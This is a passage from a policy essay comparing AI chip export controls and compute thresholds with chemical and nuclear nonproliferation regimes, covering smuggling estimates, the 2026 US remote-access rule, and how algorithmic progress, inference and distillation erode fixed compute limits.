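Other buyers switched suppliers. Syria bought from British and German companies in the 1980s and 1990s, and as Western sanctions tightened it turned to Iran, India and North Korea, among others. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* names companies and individuals in China, India and Russia among Iran's primary suppliers, though its information comes largely from American sanctions and so reflects the cases Washington chose to pursue. India joined the Australia Group in 2018. China and Russia have never joined, and the group can do little about large chemical industries in countries outside it.

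### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does about trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules are strictest for countries that have not joined. A member may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members. Since April 2000, members have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, except in weak mixtures and consumer goods. Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a non-member, the exporting country must obtain a certificate in which the buyer's government states the quantity, the end user and the peaceful purpose, and promises that the chemical will not be passed on.

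Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country whose factories need Schedule 2 chemicals has a commercial reason to join, and joining means admitting inspectors. It is hard to say how many governments joined for this reason, since most had others. A club such as the Australia Group cannot offer this incentive, because a government outside it does not gain a right to buy by accepting inspection.

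The weakness of the treaty approach is that the Convention sets no general limit on how much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical a member state may import. It relies on declarations and inspections to catch misuse. Syria and Iran are both members. Australia Group governments therefore also require licences for exports to member states, citing Article I, which forbids helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons.

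### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Khan network

The nuclear rules developed in the opposite order. The treaty came first, and supplier states later formed a group to fix its weaknesses. Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

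Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975. France was one of them, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. One advantage of a club is that it can include an important seller that will not sign the treaty. The club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, and its members agreed to sell nuclear items only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

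The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, but its guidelines are not binding. In 2008, the United States persuaded it to exempt India from the 1992 condition. China joined in 2004 and has kept building reactors for Pakistan, which does not meet the condition either, saying it had promised them before joining. Critics say such exceptions reward countries that stayed out of the treaty. Supporters of the Indian exemption replied, correctly, that it brought more of India's civil reactors under safeguards.

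Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a large trade in enrichment technology outside the group of supplier states. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan built its enrichment plant partly with components from European firms. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

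In October 2003 German and Italian officials, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. A factory in Malaysia had made them, and the company said it had not known what they were for. A trading business in Dubai had managed the order. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Two months later Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

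Malaysia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so their governments had made no commitment to its members to require licenses for these exports. That explains only part of the failure, because some of Khan's associates worked in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa, which were members. Officials in each country saw at most a fraction of the trade, much of which was in ordinary-looking metal parts. Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing offices, eventually pieced the trade together.

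Khan's customers had varying success. Libya ordered enough equipment for a plant of about 10,000 centrifuges but never operated the plant. Iran's first centrifuges were based on Khan's designs, and North Korea also went on to enrich uranium. Trade controls worked best against Libya, which had the weakest industry of the three and could not make the equipment it was missing.

The UN Security Council tried to close the gap in membership with Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. The resolution obliges every UN member to control exports of weapons-related goods, whether or not it belongs to an export-control club or has signed a treaty. A seller's government can therefore no longer answer a complaint by saying that it never agreed to any rules. Each government still writes and enforces its own law, and many have been slow to do so.

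### American chip rules, 2022 to early 2026

The United States can control advanced AI chips largely by itself for now, because American companies design most of them and the factories that make them use American technology. Its rules therefore apply even when a Taiwanese factory makes the chips and a Singaporean company resells them to a Malaysian one. Allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, restrict exports of some chipmaking machines, but the United States has written the rules on the chips.

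In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for fast chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. It denied licences for China by default (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and relied on processing power, so the rule covered those versions too. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

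The main measure since 2023 has been total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chip assumed in the threshold calculations does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have bought freely, while most other countries would have had a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Data centre operators that met security and reporting conditions could have become verified end users and received more. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the strategy as restricting everyone and then granting exceptions, so that Washington could make data centre companies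 track their chips and report where they were.

The rule was the closest the United States has come to regulating the whole trade, and companies and allies objected to it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that a simple restriction on China had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework". Anthropic, the AI company, supported the rule and argued in a 2025 submission that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

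American policy towards China also loosened. In April 2025 the government had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. China then restricted imports of the H20 itself. In January 2026 the bureau went further and ended the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell H200-class chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms:

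- Total processing performance must be below 21,000, which admits the H200 but not Nvidia's newer chips.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm their performance.
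- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

These terms protect American supply well and require some information about who will use the chips, but they don't require anyone to monitor what the chips compute. The bureau kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese firm could more easily get a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

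The abandoned worldwide rule also caused confusion about the 2023 requirement on Chinese subsidiaries, which it had absorbed. When the government said it would not enforce the new rule, exporters were unsure whether the old requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that it did. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, exporters have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, wherever the customer operates. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

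Even so, the rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad over the internet. By August the Commerce Department was mapping these arrangements, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

### The November 2026 rule and Megaspeed

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on renting computing power, which took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts supplying them later needs a licence too. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain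 one or face restrictions on future purchases. The bureau exempted systems that recommend products and posts to users of online shops and social media, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, counting linked data centres together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 16,000 per chip, that is 750 chips. If each averaged 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. The rule therefore allows small and medium training runs on rented chips but not the largest, which fits its stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models. It would be too loose to enforce the 10^24 ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

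The bureau also required licences for exports to five countries that it considers at higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter reports the sales. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which the government had never enforced. The bureau issued the new rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that officials often keep this procedure for emergencies.

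The rule appeared during a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nuclear accountants would call the other 50,000 or so, more than a third, unaccounted for. Measurement error cannot explain a gap in chips, but some of the uncounted ones may have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not include. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

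In November 2026 leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned at the board's request. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the November rule, as the bureau acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Officials had been studying rented chips since at least August, so the scandal probably sped up the rule rather than prompted it.

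On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026).

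The department had to name each company separately. In September 2025 it had published a rule that would have automatically covered the affiliates of certain listed firms, but it suspended the rule that November and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

If the reports about the paused investigation are right, the case points to a weakness in leaving control to one country. The government that polices the trade also wants its leading company to prosper, and no foreign government can demand an explanation. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group protect their own companies too, but they at least have to justify a questionable sale to the other members.

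### How many chips reached China

Huang maintained for years that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, contradicted him (Quartz). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the fullest public estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Tavenner's figure of "over 450,000" comes from this estimate. Many of the chips were newer than the H100, so the total computing power equals that of about 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

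Epoch's researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways, from diversion and from resale. For diversion, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these were in the cases against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the reports on Megaspeed. The researchers lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For resale, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each might sell in a year. The diversion estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale estimate about 700,000, and the final figure blends the two.

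The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both rely on guesses. The researchers assume that between a tenth and four-fifths of diversion is discovered, so the known cases could be anything from a small part of the trade to most of it. The methods are also not fully independent, because they share some press reports as sources.

Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, compared with Epoch's 169,000, though Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. As with chemical declarations, a mismatch proves little by itself, but this one is large and involves goods that smugglers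 are known to want. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip used for the power estimates, that would be 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that draw more power.

A stock of this size matters for any rule on training. If 450,000 chips each did 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would do 1.8 x 10^20, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half and 10^26 in about six and a half days. The chips are not all in one place. They went to many buyers, often in lots of a few hundred, and a single run across all of them would be far less efficient than this calculation implies. But the smuggled stock could make up 45 clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year.

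The controls did have some effect. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's, which implies that China had only about 9% of the world total, smuggled chips included. Without controls it would presumably have bought far more. Export controls can hold back a rival's whole industry despite some smuggling, but smuggling on this scale could defeat a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous training run.

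### Does denial buy time or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of denial see the controls as a way to keep a lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to restrict the computing power available for advanced AI, and that they should accompany American investment that widens the gap further. Opponents, including Huang, argue that Chinese companies will make their own chips if they cannot buy American ones, and that the United States will lose sales and the influence that comes from being China's supplier.

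Rhodium's December 2026 note estimates how the computing power installed in the United States would compare with the total available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In one, President Trump strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

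| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The growth of China's own chip industry matters as much by 2030 as anything Washington does. The dispute is over whether Washington's policy affects that growth. If Huang's side is entirely right, strict enforcement speeds the growth up and deals keep it slow. The gap in 2030 would then be five times under either policy. On this measure, selling would at best match denial in 2030, and China would be better supplied until then. Opponents of denial could fairly answer that the measure leaves out their main concerns, about lost revenue and the position after 2030, when American controls would no longer matter to a self-sufficient China.

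Deals are also unlikely to keep China's growth slow. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls. It restricted imports of the H20 just after Washington allowed them. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but do not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology.

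Huang's argument fits Chinese developers better than it fits their government. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for some years whenever they can get them, because Chinese chips come with unreliable and poorly documented software. If so, denying them Western chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise win, and those customers help them fix the software. The other obstacle Epoch identifies for Chinese chips is American controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production in China more expensive. Chip controls therefore raise demand for Chinese chips while equipment controls limit their supply, so chip controls are much riskier without equipment controls. The Australia Group reached a similar position when it added manufacturing equipment to its precursor list.

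How much the time matters depends on how quickly one expects AI to advance. Some advocates of strict controls, including Anthropic, think that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead. If they are right, a 12-fold gap in 2027 matters more than a gap of any size in 2030. If progress is more gradual, as Huang believes, the later years matter more. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts of influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

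### The promise of peaceful access

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the NPT's restrictions partly in return for help with nuclear energy. Article IV recognises a state's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it keeps its promise not to seek weapons. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to keep restrictions on one another's peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with the Convention.

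Both promises have caused long disputes with the suppliers' clubs. Iran and other developing countries have argued that the Australia Group breaks Article XI, because its members may refuse to sell to a state that has declared its chemicals and admitted inspectors. In August 1992, while governments were finishing the Convention, the group's members undertook to review their controls with the aim of lifting them for states that complied fully. The group continued, and its members argue that selling to a suspect buyer would breach their duty not to assist a weapons programme. Each side can cite the treaty's wording, which rules out only restrictions that are incompatible with its other obligations. A state that feels wronged can at least raise the matter at the OPCW's annual conference, where the state that refused the sale has to reply.

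Governments have made the promise to supply nuclear fuel somewhat more credible. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large power reactor, which it can sell to a member country whose supply has been cut off for reasons unrelated to its conduct. A country that can count on fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, although Iran and others have insisted on enriching anyway.

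American chip controls contain no such promise. The closest thing to one was the verified end user status in the January 2025 rule, which let a data centre buy more chips if it accepted security and reporting conditions. But the United States wrote the offer alone and abandoned it within four months, and companies that had started work on the conditions had no one to appeal to. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence because of where it operates, however careful it has been, while an American-owned competitor in the same city might not need one. The diversion risk in Malaysia is real, but the rule gives the Malaysian government little reason to help enforce it beyond fear of American penalties.

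A treaty on compute could offer access on terms that would be impossible for uranium. A supplier can lend computing time from a monitored data centre, keep the hardware and stop the service if the borrower breaks the rules. This might attract poorer countries that could not afford such a data centre. China probably would not want it, at least if American companies ran the service, because it is spending heavily to end its dependence on American chips. An operator that neither China nor the United States controls, holding a reserve of chips as the IAEA holds low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, would meet part of this objection, but the United States would have to agree to supply the chips.

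## When the input can be replaced or used more efficiently

Inspections and trade controls work only while people need the controlled input. People may find a substitute or learn to get the same result with less of it. Substitutes have been the main problem for chemical controls. Neither problem has much affected nuclear controls, because physics fixes roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs. Compute controls are vulnerable to both substitution and more efficient use.

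### Chlorine in Syria

In 2014, while ships were still removing Syria's declared chemicals, reports began of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW concluded in 2016 that government forces had done this at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. The OPCW later blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and, two months later, on Douma, where 43 people died.

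Chlorine is a poor substitute for sarin because it is far less poisonous and its smell gives people some warning. But factories and waterworks around the world use tens of millions of tonnes a year, so no government could track it the way the OPCW tracks a rare precursor. The schedules could make nerve agents harder to get, but not chlorine, although using chlorine as a weapon still broke the general purpose criterion.

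Syria's switch to chlorine was also incomplete. Its air force dropped sarin again in 2017, so chlorine partly replaced the nerve agents and partly supplemented a stock that Syria had hidden. The case therefore can't show how far a well-enforced precursor control would push a government towards less effective weapons.

### The Novichok amendment

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked on the programme, disclosed it in 1992, before governments signed the Convention, but its schedules left the agents out. Some governments preferred not to discuss them, for fear of spreading knowledge of how to make them. In March 2018 someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury.

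Article XV of the Convention gives members two ways to change the text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, a majority of all members with nobody voting against, and ratification by every government that voted for it. Technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules, follow a quicker route:

- A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it within 60 days.
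- The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
- If the Council recommends the change, members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change stands.
- If anyone objects, the yearly conference of all members decides.
- The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

Even without an objection, the process can take about a year. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia made a separate proposal. After an objection, both proposals went to the conference, which adopted them by consensus on 27 November 2019, the first time members had changed the schedules. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the poisoning.

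The general purpose criterion already covered the agent used in Salisbury, so listing it only added the Schedule 1 duties. But the list was out of date again within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list.

The Australia Group acted faster on a related gap. Early in 2020 it added about two dozen precursors of these agents to its export control list. This required only its members' agreement, but the change did not apply to other countries.

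### A precursor control on methamphetamine

Nobody has good data on how precursor controls affect weapons programmes, because the programmes are few and secret. The best measurements of a precursor control's effects come from methamphetamine. In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracks the effects using federal data on price and purity and Californian records of hospital admissions, treatment and arrests.

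| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

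The action worked better than most drug enforcement. For more than a year, fewer people needed hospital care because of the drug, though Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime. Other suppliers replaced the two companies, and most of the benefit was gone by the end of 1996.

Later restrictions had a similar result. In the 2000s U.S. states limited sales of cold medicines containing the usual methamphetamine precursor, and Mexico banned the precursor. Large producers switched to other starting chemicals, and by the early 2010s most of the methamphetamine that U.S. federal laboratories tested was made from them.

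Drug producers adapt quickly because there are many of them and each has customers waiting. A government with a secret weapons programme has fewer suppliers to turn to and more to lose if a purchase is discovered, so it may adapt more slowly. But it can also spend more, as Iraq did when it paid for plants to make its own precursors.

### Centrifuges

Nuclear controls now have to cover a much more efficient way of enriching uranium. The first large American enrichment plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. The main building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was one of the largest in the world, and such plants used so much electricity that they were hard to hide. Centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate its isotopes, need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment. Iran could fit about 3,000 of them into halls inside a mountain at Fordow.

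This made an undeclared plant much harder to find. A bomb still needed the same amount of enriched uranium, so the accounts of declared material remained just as useful. The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since the 1970s.

Uranium and plutonium also have substitutes. In 1999 the IAEA's board arranged to monitor neptunium and americium, two other elements that could in principle sustain an explosive chain reaction. But both come from reactor fuel, so a state that separates them normally already has a nuclear industry under safeguards.

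A better AI chip is like a better centrifuge, since it does the same work with less space and electricity. Better training methods reduce the amount of work needed for a given result, which has no nuclear equivalent. A threefold reduction each year is near the low end of current estimates for AI. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate since 1977, the IAEA's figure of 8 kg would have dropped to about a gram by 1985.

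### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The range is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because the lowest and highest estimates measure different things.

The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. It leaves out post-training, in which developers improve the model, largely by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, and a calculation from the falling price of AI services gave about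 3 times.

The higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement, used estimates of training compute for models released from 2023 to 2025 and their average scores on ten widely used tests. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the requirement was falling. Depending on the score, the compute required fell by a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. The median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted most was about 60.

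A critic replied that such widely scattered results showed the method was unreliable. He also objected to including Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used far more compute than they needed. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 times and the same median of 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. They agreed that 3 times a year was too low for the quantity Scher was measuring. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and the questions leak into training data, so later models may look better than they are. Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

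Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. This is the rate that matters most for a threshold, which is meant to keep a known level of danger out of reach. Catch-up should be faster than progress among the leaders, who have nobody to copy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate better methods from bigger budgets. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 results from 38 tests, and assumed a simple relationship:

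capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the gain from using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated an average *k* of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, since the models in each family shared a recipe and differed mainly in size. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential implies that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about 6-fold each year. The three families gave quite different values of *k*, so the plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold. For the models with the best methods, whatever their overall ability, the central estimate was 9-fold.

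Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews this literature and finds growth estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its writer, who worked on some of these estimates, reports a criticism that growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers found. He estimates 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems but have so far been small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published recipes and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times in six years, or slightly under 2 times a year. This is a lower bound, because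 the experiment left out post-training and used a hundred-thousandth of the draft agreement's 10^24 limit.

A government ban on research into new algorithms would not prevent most of this gain if it came from cleaning and selecting text, which companies do for many ordinary reasons.

### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose that a model needs 10^26 FLOP today. The time until the same capability needs only 10^24, a hundredth as much, depends on the yearly rate:

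years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in 4.2 years. At 60-fold a year, the same drop takes 1.1 years. A second drop, from the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP ban to about 2 x 10^23 FLOP, would put the capability within reach of 16 unmonitored chips running for a year.

| Compute needed falls each year by | From 10^26 to 10^24 | From 10^24 to what 16 chips can do in a year |
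|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| 10 times | 2 years | 8 months |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 5 months |

The draft agreement's 16-chip limit seemed to leave a comfortable safety margin earlier because such a cluster would need five years to reach 10^24. Better methods cut that margin to between five and 18 months. Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitored sites and eventually monitor smaller clusters too. He thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

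The faster rates are the hardest to extrapolate reliably. Several of Scher's steepest trend lines cover less than a year, and nobody knows whether a rate of 20 or 60 can last for two years. A government designing a limit still has to plan for that possibility, because it would learn the true rate only afterwards.

Developers may also be able to replace the large cluster by spreading one training run over many small sites, each within the permitted size. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since training a large model needs a lot of it, or lowering the permitted number of chips. The lower chip limit would bring more ordinary owners under inspection.

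### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of its progress in pretraining. The paper reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measurement in another form.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

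This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply, but it doesn't establish a new rate of algorithmic progress, because loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more compute. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the steep improvement reflects OpenAI catching up and should level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, expects progress to keep accelerating, though he notes that the test collection was small.

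Pachocki wants developers to use the measurement for shared safety limits. A limit on loss would capture improvements in pretraining methods that a FLOP limit misses, because better methods lower the loss even without extra compute. But loss describes a finished model, so inspectors would have to test the model instead of counting chips, and they would lose the advantages of controlling an input.

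Loss also leaves out the gains from post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out when he published the company's own curve on 4 December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to do more of it.

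Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. He compared 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose pretraining was equally good, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A FLOP limit that counted only pretraining would not restrict the remaining progress either.

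### Longer inference

A developer can also get better results from a model after training it. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and a program can run a model many times on one problem and keep the best attempt. Both methods use more compute to answer each question, and training thresholds don't count that compute.

Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more compute during inference. His figures are illustrative, not measured, but the effect is large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

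Whether chip controls can still catch such use depends on how much computing a dangerous task needs. If a very large model does 2 x 10^12 operations for each word it writes, an answer that takes 10,000 words of reasoning needs 2 x 10^16 FLOP. The 16-chip cluster assumed earlier could do that in about three seconds, and a thousand times as much reasoning would take it about 52 minutes.

Someone with one hard question could therefore use a thousand times more inference without a large data centre, but running thousands of copies of the model with that much inference each, for a research programme for instance, would take thousands of such clusters. Barnett similarly says that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Monitoring those clusters would protect against automated research better than against a single request for help with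 a weapon.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes less compute than learning the same skill from raw text, because the stronger model has already worked out the answers. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train.

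Distillation reduces the compute that the student model's developer needs, but somebody had to train the teacher first. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their estimate. Scher's estimate of catch-up includes them, which is one reason it is higher.

Distillation weakens American export controls more than it would weaken a worldwide ban on large training runs. The best teacher models are in the United States, and their developers sell answers to customers around the world. A Chinese company short of chips can train on the answers it collects, even if no chip is smuggled. Under a worldwide ban, nobody could train a new teacher. Developers could still distil existing models, but it would be hard to push the results far beyond the models they learned from. Commenters on Scher's work pointed out this limit in reply to his more worrying numbers, though they could not say how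 much of the measured progress came from distillation.

### Does the frontier still need the most compute?

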